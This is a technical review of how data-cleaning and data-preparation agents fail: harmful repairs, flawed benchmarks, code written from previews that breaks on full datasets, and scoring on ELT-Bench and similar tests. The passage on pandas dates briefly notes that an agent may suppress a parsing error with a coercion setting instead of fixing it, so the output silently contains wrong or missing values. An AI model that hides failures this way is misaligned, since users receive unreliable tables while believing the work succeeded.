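| + conservative repair policy | 0.421 | 0% |

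The conventional program found the most errors, but none of the configurations was much use at repairing them. The study's "safe repair" rate can obscure this because it counts any repair to an injected error that should be repaired, even if the proposed value is wrong. By this measure, 77% of the conventional program's repairs were safe. Another 6% targeted cases it should have left alone or referred to someone, and the remaining 17% matched no injected case.

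The conservative policy allows a repair only if the error is clear, the evidence supports the rule and the change is reversible. Otherwise the agent flags the value, preserves it or refers it to a person. With this policy, the agent damaged no valid values, but it also made no repairs. The previous configuration had damaged no valid values either, so the lack of damage can't be attributed to the policy. On the original data, adding the policy raised the share of decisions referred to a person from 2% to 11%, average token use from about 10,100 to 14,800, and average running time from 34 to 139 seconds.

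These results show little about what a stronger model could do. Fadlallah tested one small model, gave it at most ten sample records, and reported no significance tests. The results are still informative about repair, because the model made almost no correct repairs even after the Python checks had improved detection, and detecting a wrong cell is often not enough to determine what it should contain.

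### TabClean's guarded programs

*TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person first corrects a sample of rows, between 110 and 369 in the tests. Language models then diagnose the errors, plan repairs and write a Python program. The system runs the program on the sample, compares every cell with the person's corrections, and revises the program until it stops improving. The best version cleans the full table without calling a model again.

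Each repair in the program has a guard, a condition that must hold before the program changes a cell. The guard has four parts:

- the value matches a known error pattern;
- it doesn't already have the desired form;
- the sample or its statistics support the repair;
- the cell belongs to the column or group for which the repair is intended.

In a table of tax records, for example, one repair turns "7.0" into "7". The program makes this change only when a value consists of digits and a decimal point followed by zeros alone, so it leaves 1.9519792 unchanged. It also leaves doubtful cells as they are.

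In the June 2026 evaluation, TabClean reached a precision of 1.00 on five of six benchmarks and 0.99 on the sixth, with recall between 0.68 and 0.98. It had the best F1 of five systems on every benchmark except one of hospital records, where two older systems found more of the errors. With a sample of only ten corrected rows, its F1 on that benchmark fell from 0.87 to 0.13. Across the benchmarks, precision stayed high when the sample was small, so TabClean mostly missed errors instead of damaging valid cells. The main tests used a mix of GPT-5 models, which averaged an F1 of 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone averaged 0.93.

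In calculating precision, Wang and colleagues count a false positive only if the program changes a clean cell. If it replaces one wrong value with another, they count that as a missed error. A program that changed 100 wrong cells and got 50 right would have a precision of 100% by their rule and 50% by the definition above. Their figures support the claim that guards protect valid cells, but they don't show that every repair was right.

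A guard also depends on the corrected sample. In the tax benchmark, the reference output has no leading zeros in ZIP codes, so the program turns 00627 into 627, which is scored as correct. Real US ZIP codes have five digits. A company that copied this rule would damage valid codes and could no longer match them with other tables.

### Injected errors and faulty references

Researchers often inject errors into clean data because they then know every correct value. *REIN* (2023), a benchmark of cleaning methods, had two real datasets that met its conditions, so it used a tool called BART to inject errors into others. Such errors can look artificial. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BART turning "Forrest Gump" into "Forrest GumX", whereas a real table might contain the title of another film. "GumX" is easy to spot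 because the word doesn't exist, while the other film's title is valid but in the wrong row. One widely used set of hospital records has the same weakness, since an x replaces a character in 508 of its 509 wrong cells.

Liu and colleagues trained a language model, TableEG, to generate errors, using real errors from 12 datasets. On their measure of similarity to real errors, TableEG averaged 78% and BART 49%. However, they calculated the measure from TableEG's own internal representations, which may favour it. A simpler measure is how closely the spread of errors across columns matches that of the real errors. On a table of flights, the match was 82% for TableEG and 35% for BART. On a table of beers, it was 40% and 16%. TableEG's errors on the beer table differed considerably from the real ones even though it had been trained on part of both tables.

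Fadlallah likewise warns that injected errors may be more regular, visible or reversible than natural ones, so high scores on them are weak evidence of performance on a company's own data. Tests with injected errors reveal harmful corrections only if they also include unusual but valid values, and this study had just five in each copy.

*Extending GouDa* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial data, notes another problem with real benchmark tables: language models already know the common ones. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this knowledge by replacing film titles with invented names. In 190 rows, the year column listed three consecutive years, and the middle one was usually right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the right year in 91% of these rows with the real titles and in 18% with invented ones, although the candidate years were the same. A separate test found no evidence that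 the models had memorised the table's rows, so the advantage seems to come from knowing the films. For formatting errors in the beer table, renaming made no significant difference for seven of eight models. A company whose customers are unknown to the models can therefore expect benchmark results to carry over better for formatting than for facts.

The reference data can also be wrong. In Rayyan, a table of medical articles, the supposedly clean version turns the date 1/1/13 into 1/13/01. Yang and colleagues matched 44 of these dates to entries in PubMed, a database of medical literature. The "dirty" date had the right publication year in 42 cases, while the "clean" one had the wrong year in 43. Of the 461 repairs for which TabClean received credit on Rayyan, 434 reproduce this harmful conversion, which the program had learned from the corrected sample, as intended.

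### Hiding known values and comparing distributions

A common way to test imputation is to hide some known values, let the agent fill them in, and measure the error. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare five language models with six other methods on 29 datasets, hiding up to 20% of the values under each of the three mechanisms. Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on public datasets. On artificial data, conventional methods such as MICE, which predicts each incomplete column from the others, did better. The researchers had asked Gemini to suggest the 20 public datasets because it would probably name ones it had seen. The models' lead on those datasets may not extend to private data, which is another reason for a team to run the test on its own table.

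Testing imputation by hiding known values and filling them in can badly underestimate the error when values are missing not at random. Suppose a team hides 16 of the 80 observed temperatures at random and fills them with the mean of the rest. The typical error is about 10 degrees. The 20 readings that are really missing average 40 degrees above the observed mean, with a standard deviation of 10, so their typical error is √(40² + 10²), or about 41 degrees. Hiding the 16 hottest observed readings is a harsher test, but it still gives an error of only about 18 degrees if the observed readings are normally distributed, because the team can hide only recorded values and the sensor recorded none of the hottest temperatures.

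A study of disaster preparedness, *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), tested imputation under several patterns of deletion. One pattern removed a whole block of answers from the most vulnerable respondents, which left 60% of that block missing. The study also required every answer it had not deleted to stay exactly the same. This check is easy to run and also works in deployment, where the agent's task is to fill the gaps and the original values are available for comparison.

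Another test compares the column's distribution before and after filling. It would catch the mean-filled temperatures, because the standard deviation drops from 10 to 8.9 and 20 cells contain the same number. But if the agent fills the gaps with random draws from the observed readings, the two distributions match and the test passes, although the mean is still 8 degrees too low. The true readings would fail, since restoring them changes the mean to 58 and the standard deviation to 18.9. The comparison is therefore more useful for flagging columns to investigate than for deciding whether the filled values are correct.

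### Keeping the original value and leaving doubtful cells alone

An agent can keep the original value in a separate column and record a reason for each change:

| order_id | amount_original | amount | reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 4000 | 200 | outlier capped |
| 82 | (missing) | 50 | filled with the mean |
| 83 | 35 | 35 | |

Preserving the original values makes a harmful correction reversible and easier to find, though it doesn't prevent one. In the example with 150 changes, a reviewer can list the changed cells instead of searching all 4,000. A random sample of 30 changes would contain about 12 harmful ones. The reviewer still needs an invoice or another source to recognise them, and the list doesn't include the ten errors that the agent missed. When the agent merges customers, it has to keep both customer numbers, or nobody can separate the records again. Fadlallah's agents wrote scripts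 that preserved the original values, and all 72 scripts ran successfully, so the method is practical even with a small model.

The extra column also shows an analyst that the agent filled in 20 of the 100 temperatures with estimates. The analyst can then repeat the calculation with other values, such as 90 instead of 50.

The agent can also leave a doubtful cell alone. Suppose that a cell is wrong with probability q, and that if it is wrong, the agent finds the right value with probability r. Changing the cell removes an error with probability q × r and creates one with probability 1 − q. On average, the change helps only if

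q × r > 1 − q

An agent that always finds the right value should change a cell if the cell is more likely wrong than right. If it finds the right value only half the time, the probability that the cell is wrong, q, has to exceed two thirds. The threshold is higher still where a wrong repair does more harm than an uncorrected error, as it might in patient records. These probabilities are hard to estimate without a reference, but a corrected sample like TabClean's gives a rough idea of them.

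Leaving a cell empty doesn't remove the bias from missing data. The usual averaging functions in SQL and pandas skip missing values, so the 80 temperatures still average 50, although the count of 80 at least shows that 20 readings are missing. The team also has to relax its test against missing values to allow empty cells.

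## Code that works on a sample and fails on the full dataset

An agent usually writes its code after looking at a preview of the data, such as the first few rows. The code then runs on rows that nobody has looked at. If those rows contain a date format, category or placeholder that the preview lacked, the code may process them wrongly without raising an error.

### Why agents work from previews

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. If a table row takes 30 tokens (the word fragments that models read), a million rows take 30 million, which is too many for the context and expensive to process even in portions. Wide tables are also a problem. Khurana (2026) estimates in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* that the column names and types of a 200-column table take about 20,000 tokens, before any values are included. Zhou and colleagues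 describe a cheaper approach in which the model writes a program once and the program processes the rows.

Agents also work under time limits. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of data science agents, allows 20 turns per session and one hour per step, and its agents see tables as short text extracts. An agent can also fail when it tries to handle all the data itself. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), one agent read the first five lines of a CSV file to learn its structure, then processed the file successfully with Python. Another copied the data into the code it was writing and got stuck in a loop of incoherent output.

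### From an unseen case to a silent error

Suppose the shop's full order history has a million rows. Most dates put the month first, as in 03-25-2025, but the 1,000 orders from one branch put the day first, as in 25-03-2025. The agent previews 100 rows, sees only month-first dates and lets pandas infer the date format.

Before version 2.0, pandas could change date format partway through a column. *PDEP-4* (Gorelli, 2022), the proposal that ended this, shows pandas reading 12-01-2000 as 1 December and 13-01-2000 as 13 January, with no warning. Newer versions infer the format from the first non-missing value and apply it to the whole column. By default, a date that doesn't fit raises an error, so the shop's script stops at 25-03-2025.

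The agent now has an error message and a quick way to get rid of it. According to the pandas documentation, the setting `errors="coerce"` turns every date that fails to parse into a missing value. If the branch's orders are spread evenly over the year, its 1,000 dates come out like this:

| Date as the branch wrote it | Result with `errors="coerce"` | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| 25-03-2025 (day above 12) | missing | about 605 |
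| 05-03-2025 (day 12 or below) | 3 May instead of 5 March | about 362 |
| 04-04-2025 (day equals month) | correct | about 33 |

If the shop asked for revenue by month, the default pandas grouping would drop the 605 orders without a date. With `format="mixed"`, pandas infers the format of each date separately. This would read the 605 dates correctly and leave no missing values, but the 362 wrong dates would remain.

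An agent can also choose the wrong column type from a sample. The amounts in the preview are 40, 75 and 20, so the agent converts the column to whole numbers. In the full dataset, pandas then cuts 19.99 to 19 without a warning. If 1,000 orders lose 50 cents each on average, the total falls by 500 out of 50 million, which is too little for most reconciliation checks to detect.

Code written from a sample often assigns unfamiliar categories to a default. An agent that has seen only "shipped" and "cancelled" might write a rule that labels "shipped" as complete, "cancelled" as void and everything else as open. A "refused" parcel later in the dataset would then count as an open order. Category lists change in real data. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested open-weight models on a longitudinal survey whose earlier rounds had more specific ethnicity labels than later ones.

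A rare pattern can also have a large effect. Some systems write a placeholder such as 9999.99 for a missing number. If 1,000 of the million orders contain it and the others average 50, the overall average rises to about 60. Khurana traced 18 failures on KramaBench, a benchmark of 105 scientific data tasks, to placeholders that silently distorted totals and averages.

In other cases the agent's code never reads the rest of the data. While developing a script, an agent may load only part of a file to save time:

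```python
orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv", nrows=1000)
```

If the row limit stays in the final version, a row-count check will catch it in a table with one row per order, but not in a table of revenue by region, which has four rows either way. Much the same happens when a web service delivers records in pages of 100 and the script requests only the first page, or when July's file has a different name from the other eleven and the script skips it.

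Testing can also add duplicate rows. If the agent loads its 100 preview rows into the real table as a trial and later loads the full file, those 100 orders appear twice. The table then has 1,000,100 rows instead of 1,000,000, an excess of 0.01%.

### The chance of missing a rare pattern

If a fraction p of the rows has an unseen pattern, a random preview of n rows misses it with probability

(1 − p)^n

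For the branch with day-first dates, p is 0.001. The table also gives the figures for a pattern one tenth as common:

| Rows in a random preview | Chance of missing 1,000 cases in a million | Chance of missing 100 cases in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 10,000 | below 0.01% | 37% |

If one branch's orders make up one row in a thousand, a random preview needs about 3,000 rows (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999) to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The rule of thumb is 3/p rows, where p is the share of rows with the pattern, and the size of the full table hardly matters. If the table has five unrelated patterns, each in one row per thousand, 3,000 random rows include all five only about 77% of the time.

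Including a case in the preview doesn't guarantee that the model will handle it. Three thousand rows contain three of the branch's orders on average, and at 30 tokens a row the model would have to find them in 90,000 tokens of text. One of the three will probably have a day of 12 or below and look like any other date.

The formula holds only if every row is equally likely to be in the preview, which isn't the case when the agent prints the first rows of a file, the easiest ones to print. If the shop's file lists its branches one after another and this branch comes last, the agent would have to read 999,001 rows from the top to reach the first unusual date. A preview of the first 3,000 rows would always miss the pattern, while a random preview of the same size would miss it 5% of the time.

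Drawing rows at random from the whole file solves the ordering problem. Taking ten rows from each branch works even better here because it guarantees ten rows from the relevant branch, but the agent must first suspect that the branches differ. Pandas infers a date format from a single value. Gorelli mentions using a random sample of values as a possible improvement but leaves it out of the proposal.

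### Loud and silent failures at full scale

Code that meets an unseen case may crash, or it may finish and return a wrong result. Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, had GPT-4o write functions from an example table and its transformed version, then ran the functions on tables the model had not seen. In one example, a column contained 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the generated code used these numbers as positions in a list. The new table had 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, so the program crashed with an index error. In another task, which was to extract the years in which authors had died, the code turned 2-Dec-65 into 2065 and finished without an error.

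*AssistedDS* (2025) records another crash, in which model-written code expected dates like "2012-01-01 00:00:00" and failed on "1/1/2012 0:00". A crash at least gives the agent a chance to add the second format, though the agent may suppress the error instead.

In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, scripts written by the weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, ran without warnings and produced well-formed variables. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the errors. The comparison doesn't show how many of them came from cases the model hadn't seen.

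### Experimental evidence

A direct test would take code that an agent wrote from a sample, run it on both the sample and the full dataset, and count how often only the sample result is correct. No such experiment appears to have been published, so more is known about why the code fails than about how often it does.

The nearest comparison is in *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 306 data preparation tasks. *PrepBench* reports irregular input data in 112 of the tasks, and in about a third of those, values of the same type came in different formats. Ten models each received an unambiguous request and a small sample. In one condition, the model wrote its code straight away. In the other, it could first profile the data by writing a program to scan and summarise the full tables. In the May 2026 results, profiling raised the accuracy of GPT-5.1-Codex by 10 points, to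 85%, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 by 4 points. Several models changed little, and DevStral 2 and GPT-4o did worse.

Some of the 10 points are probably unrelated to unseen rows. Profiling helped most consistently with faulty column headers, which the models often ignored even when the sample showed them. But most of the tasks have no more than 1,000 rows, so a small sample leaves out less than it would in a company's order history. Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models misread partial clues in the profile and clean too much, which would explain why more information sometimes made results worse.

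In *CODA-BENCH* (2026), GPT-5.5, running in the agent framework OpenHands, had fairly stable accuracy on groups of tasks with less than 3 GB of data. Accuracy fell above that size and was close to zero for several groups above 8 GB. It was also lower where few of the available files were relevant. These are correlations between groups of different tasks, and they don't separate wrong tables from crashes or abandoned runs. They show that large datasets are hard for a recent model, but not that previews are the reason.

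### Running the code on everything

Before accepting a result, a team should run the code on the full dataset. This exposes failures that raise errors, and the other checks on the full data depend on it. It also takes much less time than having a model read the data. On Khurana's artificial business tables, the average time rose only from 6.9 seconds at 1,000 rows to 9.1 seconds at a million.

Khurana's system tries code on 10, 100 and 1,000 rows before running it on all of them. Small trials tend to expose faults that affect most rows. In one astronomy task, a trial on 100 rows exposed a fault in how the files were read. They had no header row, so pandas used the first measurements as column names, and a later merge multiplied the rows by 260.

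An optional feature skips the full run if the trials look stable. It scores whether column names and types stay the same, whether row counts follow a consistent pattern, whether running time grows no faster than the data, and how many trial sizes the code has passed. On 11 pipelines, this was 91% accurate with no false positives and saved about 29% of the running time. But none of the four scores is based on the values in the data, and a random sample of 1,000 rows misses a one-in-a-thousand pattern 37% of the time. When the full run takes only seconds, the time saved doesn't justify that risk.

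### Counting parsing failures

A team can count, for each column, the values that were present in the source and missing after conversion:

```python
raw = orders["order_date"]
parsed = pd.to_datetime(raw, format="%m-%d-%Y", errors="coerce")
failed = parsed.isna() & raw.notna()
print(failed.sum(), raw[failed].head(10))
```

For the shop, this prints 605 and ten examples. The count excludes the 362 dates that parsed wrongly, but the examples can be traced to the branch that writes the day first. Reading all of that branch's dates as day-first fixes both the 605 and the 362.

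The count should be exact, because percentage thresholds can miss these failures. Khurana's monitoring rules issue a warning when the share of missing values rises by 20 percentage points or a step drops 30% of the rows. *VDSAgents* (2025), another agent system, by default accepts a cleaned table that keeps more than 85% of its rows. The 605 failures are 0.06% of the orders and would pass all three rules. Even the loss of one month in twelve, about 8% of the rows, would pass the two rules on row counts.

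*Schemas That Hold* (2026) uses a stricter rule for loading scientific tables into a database. The system sets aside every value it can't load, and the loaded and set-aside rows must add up exactly to the incoming rows. This held for 45.1 million values in four datasets. The set-aside values included 18 protein measurements for which the source file contained only Excel's error code #NUM!. The reasons for rejection can also point to a larger problem. In an earlier version of the same dataset, 32,453 rows looked like duplicates because the export lacked the columns that distinguished measurements.

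### Coverage by file and period

The same sum works for each source file:

| File | Rows in file | Loaded | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 84,000 | 83,950 | 50 |
| July | 82,000 | 0 | 0 |
| August | 85,000 | 85,000 | 0 |

A script can skip July's file even though the figures for June and August add up. If the script reports only on files it has read, July won't appear in the table, so the list of files has to come from the folder or the sender. Where data arrive in pages, the team can compare the number of records received with the total that the web service reports, if it reports one.

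A file can also be incomplete before the agent receives it. If July's export stopped on the 15th, the script can load every row and still miss half the month. Counting orders by day exposes the gap if someone knows the shop was open on the missing days. The count should include a separate line for orders with no date. It may also reveal dates whose day and month were swapped. For example, if the history ends in June 2026, an order from 11 March 2026 that the code reads as 3 November will fall after the end of the history.

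### Testing rare values

A test on ordinary rows has the same weakness as a preview. A better test set includes each column's extremes, its least common categories and its unusual formats. To find the formats, the agent can replace every digit with a 9 and count the patterns in the whole column:

```python
raw.str.replace(r"\d", "9", regex=True).value_counts(dropna=False)
```

Replacing every digit with 9 and counting the distinct patterns may reduce a million dates to a few lines, which fit easily into the model's context. If 1,000 dates are written like 25.03.2025, they appear on their own line as 99.99.9999. This method doesn't reveal the branch's dates, because they use hyphens like all the others. The agent could find them by counting how often the first number exceeds 12, but it has to come up with that check.

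Someone must also decide the right output for each rare value. A rule that no author can have died in the future rejects 2065, but it wouldn't detect a 1915 death that the code recorded as 2015.

### Running the script twice

A script is idempotent, or safe to rerun, if a second run on the same input leaves the result unchanged. This matters because agents and schedulers retry after failures, sometimes when the first attempt has already written its data. If the script appends rows, such a retry would turn 1,000 orders worth 50,000 into 2,000 orders worth 100,000.

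The usual protection is a key. In PostgreSQL, if the target table requires unique order_ids, the script can skip orders that are already there:

```sql
INSERT INTO orders_clean
SELECT * FROM new_orders
ON CONFLICT (order_id) DO NOTHING;
```

This also ignores corrections, so if the shop changes an amount in the source, the old amount stays. `DO UPDATE` can overwrite it. For data without a key, the script can delete a whole month and reload it in a single transaction, so a failure halfway leaves the old data in place. Removing identical rows is riskier, because a customer may have bought the same thing twice.

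To test this, the team runs the script twice and compares the tables row by row, ignoring columns that are expected to differ, such as the loading time. It should also interrupt a run partway and restart it, because real reruns often follow an interruption. Passing shows only that rerunning the script does no harm. If the script reads 5 March as 3 May, it will do so on both runs and the tables will still match.

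## What data-agent benchmarks reveal

Worked examples show how an agent can deliver a wrong table, but not how often agents do so. Most available figures come from benchmarks, in which evaluators give agents tasks and compare the results with reference solutions. A score therefore depends on the agent, what the evaluators compare, and whether their reference solutions are right.

### What each scoring method can detect

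Evaluators may check only a final answer, compare the delivered table column by column with a reference output, or run assertions, which test properties that a correct table must have. Suppose the shop's agent has to add a region to each of the 1,000 orders and then name the region with the highest revenue, which is North by a wide margin. The assertions require unique order_ids, no missing orders and a total of 50,000.

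| Delivered table | Final answer | Columns that match | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 orders lost | right | 0 of 4 | fail |
| 40 orders with another customer's region | right | 3 of 4 | pass |
| Regions written in capitals | right, ignoring case | 3 of 4 | pass |

Neither error is large enough to change the final answer, so checking only that answer misses both. The column comparison detects both, but it gives the table with wrong regions the same score as the table that differs only in capitalization. The assertions miss the wrong regions because none of them tests a region.

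Evaluators also decide whether to give partial credit. If they require every column to match, all three tables score zero. If they count matching columns, the second and third tables score 75%.

### ELT-Bench

*ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) gives agents 100 tasks that run from raw sources to finished warehouse tables, with 835 source tables and 203 target tables in total. The sources sit in two kinds of database, a web service, cloud storage and flat files, to imitate the scattered data of a real company, and 60 tasks use all five.

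Most of the data come from the BIRD benchmark, and many target columns are generalised versions of its questions. For example, "Which film directed by Abbas Kiarostami has the highest average score?" becomes a column listing each director's best-rated film. Jin and colleagues favoured questions with more complicated queries, so the tasks are probably harder than a company's average request.

The benchmark measures both the share of tasks in which the agent loads all the source data and the share of the 203 target tables in which every column matches the reference output. In the original 2025 tests, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got 3.9% of the tables right.

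In March 2026, Zanoli and colleagues tested a newer model in SWE-Agent, one of the original frameworks, and then corrected the benchmark:

| Model and version of the benchmark | Tasks with all data loaded | Correct target tables |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, original | 37% | 2 of 203 (1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original | 96% | 46 of 203 (22.66%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, corrected | 96% | 66 of 203 (32.51%) |

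The first improvement came from changing the model and the second from changing the benchmark. The Sonnet 4.5 results come from one run of 100 tasks, which took over two days and cost $343, so it's unclear how much they would vary from run to run.

As more loading jobs succeed, the agent has more chances to make silent errors. A failed loading job is easy to notice because the data are missing from the warehouse. With Sonnet 3.5, 63 tasks failed at this stage, so the agent could have built a wrong table from complete data in at most 37. With Sonnet 4.5, the agent built tables that differed from the reference in 81 tasks, and in 69 of them at least one difference was the agent's fault. The newer model therefore probably produced more wrong tables, although it also produced more correct ones.

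### The agent's errors

Those 81 tasks contained 660 mismatched columns, spread over 136 tables. Zanoli and colleagues attributed 442 of them to the agent:

| Cause | Columns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed SQL logic | 221 | a wrong formula or a reversed condition |
| Wrong type of join | 157 | an inner join that drops valid rows |
| Wrong data source | 38 | the right table but the wrong column |
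| Missing domain knowledge | 16 | "winnings" read as race victories instead of points |
| Different method of generating keys | 6 | rows that no longer pair up with the reference |
| Mishandled missing values | 4 | nulls sorted to the wrong end |

Flawed logic and wrong joins account for 378 of the 442 columns, or 86%. Zanoli and colleagues conclude that agents usually understand what to compute but make mistakes in constructing the SQL. But a wrong formula may come from a misunderstanding, so the two kinds of error are hard to separate.

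Many recurring mistakes produce well-formed values. If a column should name the customer who spent the most, an agent may sort the customers by spending and keep the first with `LIMIT 1`. When two customers tie, the query returns one of them arbitrarily. An agent may also filter for "USA" in a table that stores "United States" and get a count of zero. In 12 columns across eight databases, the mismatch with the reference involved whitespace, for instance because the agent had trimmed text that the reference left untrimmed.

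One bad join can make a whole table wrong, so the 442 columns are not all independent mistakes. In the shop's case, losing 40 orders makes all four columns wrong. The affected tables in ELT-Bench had about five mismatched columns each. If every bad join affected five columns, the 157 columns would come from about 31 bad joins.

The scores on the corrected benchmark also suggest that mismatches cluster in certain tables. SWE-Agent matched 1,854 of 2,202 columns (84%), in tables with about 11 columns each. If mismatches occurred independently, about 15% of the tables (0.84^11) would be fully correct, but 34% were (66 of 194). Mistakes that affect several columns at once would explain this, but so would some tables being harder than others.

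### Faulty reference outputs

The remaining 218 mismatches, or 33%, were caused by errors in the benchmark, and they affected 67 of the 81 tasks. To find them, Zanoli and colleagues used an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to search for a query that would reproduce each reference column exactly. It succeeded for 630 of the 660 columns. A data engineer then reviewed every case and decided whether the agent or the benchmark had caused the mismatch. When three other people classified a sample of 50 columns, they agreed on the cause 94.7% of the time.

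In 156 of the 218 columns, the comparison script rejected a value equivalent to the reference. One column asked for each country's "GNP growth rate". For Aruba, the agent gave 0.0441 and the reference had the same rate as a percentage, 4.41. All 178 values differed by a factor of exactly 100, so the column scored zero although the formula was right.

Another 32 columns had ambiguous descriptions. A request for matches won "in the 2010 season" could refer to the season that ended in 2010 or the one that began then. The agent chose the first and the reference used the second, so they agreed for only about 40% of the teams.

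For the last 30 columns, no reasonable query gave the reference values. One column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user" of a website. The reference marked 56 posts by two users with a reputation of exactly 995, who ranked around 306th. An agent that chose the user with the highest reputation would match 98.63% of the 91,966 rows, but the column would still fail.

Jin and colleagues make a smaller error of this kind in an example explaining their target columns. Under the description, a director gets a 1 for making "at least 10" films in a certain period, but the accompanying query requires more than ten. A director with exactly ten films therefore gets a 1 from an agent that follows the description and a 0 from the query.

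Zanoli and colleagues tried to repair the 30 faulty columns by asking three data engineers to write queries for them independently. On average, two engineers got the same result for only 57.8% of the columns, and for six columns all three results differed. The agent's proposed corrections matched an engineer's result less often, 36.7% of the time, so the researchers removed the columns. The 57.8% covers only these 30 disputed cases and doesn't measure how often engineers agree about ordinary tables. The disagreements do show that some requests have no single correct output until somebody supplies the missing rule.

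An agent could ask the user for the missing rule. *kRAIG* (Siva, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that questions the user before it builds anything. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent scored 25% on transformations, against 12.5% for the best alternative. This is weak evidence that questions prevent silent errors, because the test used only eight ELT-Bench tasks and the missing details described in the paper were more about setting up a database than about what a column means.

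The corrected benchmark, ELT-Bench-Verified, leaves out the 30 columns and uses a more tolerant comparison script. The new script alone would have raised the number of correct tables from 46 to 61, and removing the columns alone would have raised it to 50. A second agent with Sonnet 4.5 improved from 41 to 66, which suggests that the corrections weren't tailored to the first agent. The 32 ambiguous columns remain because Zanoli and colleagues regard coping with unclear requests as part of an agent's job.

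The corrected benchmark's more tolerant script can also accept wrong values. It accepts a growth rate of 0.0441, which would be wrong by a factor of 100 in a company whose other growth figures are percentages.

The script may still be too strict. Three engineers examined 15 columns that both versions of the script had rejected, and judged seven of them equivalent to the reference. If the same proportion held for all 474 such columns, about 221 more mismatches would be harmless, and the agent's share would fall by about half. But 15 columns are a small sample, and the reported results are inconsistent. The script rejected all 15, so it should have agreed with the engineers on the other eight, yet Zanoli and colleagues report that it agreed on none. The figure of 442 is therefore uncertain and may be too high.

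The audit examined only columns that failed, so it would have missed any column that passed because the agent's output and the reference contained the same mistake.

### Wrong data, wrong plans and wrong code

The Data Agent Benchmark of Ma and colleagues scores final answers. They based its design on interviews with business customers of Hasura, which sells a data agent called PromptQL and employs some of the authors. The benchmark has 54 questions about 12 public datasets. Every question requires data from several databases, 47 require extracting values from free text, and 26 involve keys that don't match as written. A book might be bid_123 in one database and bref_123 in another, and in one dataset a quarter of the identifiers have trailing spaces.

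The researchers calculated the reference answers from the original data, before they altered the keys and text, so the reference answers are less likely to share an agent's cleaning mistakes. However, the grading is lenient because an answer passes if it contains the right value, so "North and South" passes when the right answer is "North".

Each model attempted every question 50 times. In the March 2026 results, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 38%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, 9%. GPT-5-mini (30%) beat the larger GPT-5.2 (25%), and Kimi K2 scored 23%. Hasura later ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times per question and reported 44% with the same simple agent and 51% with PromptQL, its own product.

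Ma and colleagues then sampled 1,147 runs that had finished with a wrong answer and had GPT-5 assign each to one cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong implementation | 45% | a search for "MALE" that also matches "FEMALE" |
| Wrong plan | 40% | averaging the books' average ratings instead of all the reviews |
| Wrong data selection | 15% | looking for a book's language in the wrong column |

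A wrong plan can change an answer considerably. Suppose one book has 99 reviews with an average of 3 stars, and another has a single review with 5 stars. The average of the two books' averages is 4, but the average of all 100 reviews is 3.02. Both are possible ratings, so both would pass a range check.

These results fit the ELT-Bench audit, in which the wrong data source explained only 38 of the agent's 442 mismatches. In both benchmarks, agents usually found the right data and then made a mistake in the calculation. The percentages are approximate because a run can contain several mistakes and three authors derived the main categories from just 30 failed runs on one dataset.

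No model answered any of the patent questions correctly in any run. Patent dates appear in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". The agents tried to extract them with fixed text patterns that missed some variants, and never switched to a better method. A similar pattern for publication years sometimes matched four digits of a book's ISBN, producing a wrong value that looked like a year.

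Repeated attempts help less than they seem to. The researchers estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts is right with

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of runs, c is the number of correct ones, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. For a question that an agent answers correctly in 5 of 50 runs, pass@1 is 10% and pass@5 is 42%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 69% at k = 50. But a user without a reference answer can't tell which attempt is the right one.

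### KramaBench and DABstep

*KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 104 tasks from fields such as archaeology, astronomy and wildfire prevention. An agent has to find the relevant data among some 1,700 files, clean and combine it, and give an answer. The best system, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 50%. It scored only 59% when given just the files it needed, so most of its failures were not caused by trouble finding the data.

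One task requires counting the beaches in a file of water tests. The "Beach Name" column contains entries such as "Cliff Pond (DCR) @ Main", which combine a beach with a sampling location, so counting the distinct entries counts sampling locations instead of beaches. This mistake about grain still produces a plausible whole number. Both agents the researchers examined on this task got the count wrong.

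KramaBench gives partial credit for some numerical answers. The score is 1 / (1 + e), where e is the error divided by the size of the correct answer. If fan-out doubled one of these answers, e would be 1 and the agent would still get half the credit. KramaBench marks exact counts as either right or wrong.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. *SynthCorp* argues that newer models quickly reach near-maximum scores on benchmarks with fixed data and tasks, including KramaBench, the Data Agent Benchmark and DABstep, a 2025 test of multi-step reasoning about data. *SynthCorp* proposes a replacement for these benchmarks, so it has an interest in this argument, but the older scores are still a poor guide to current models.

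### Assertions in data-eng-bench

Snowflake, which sells a cloud data warehouse and an agent called CoCo, has tested newer models on data-eng-bench, a benchmark it built with Bespoke Labs. The benchmark has 103 tasks, all set in one retail warehouse with 579 source tables. The agent builds new tables in 84 tasks and repairs a faulty table in the other 19.

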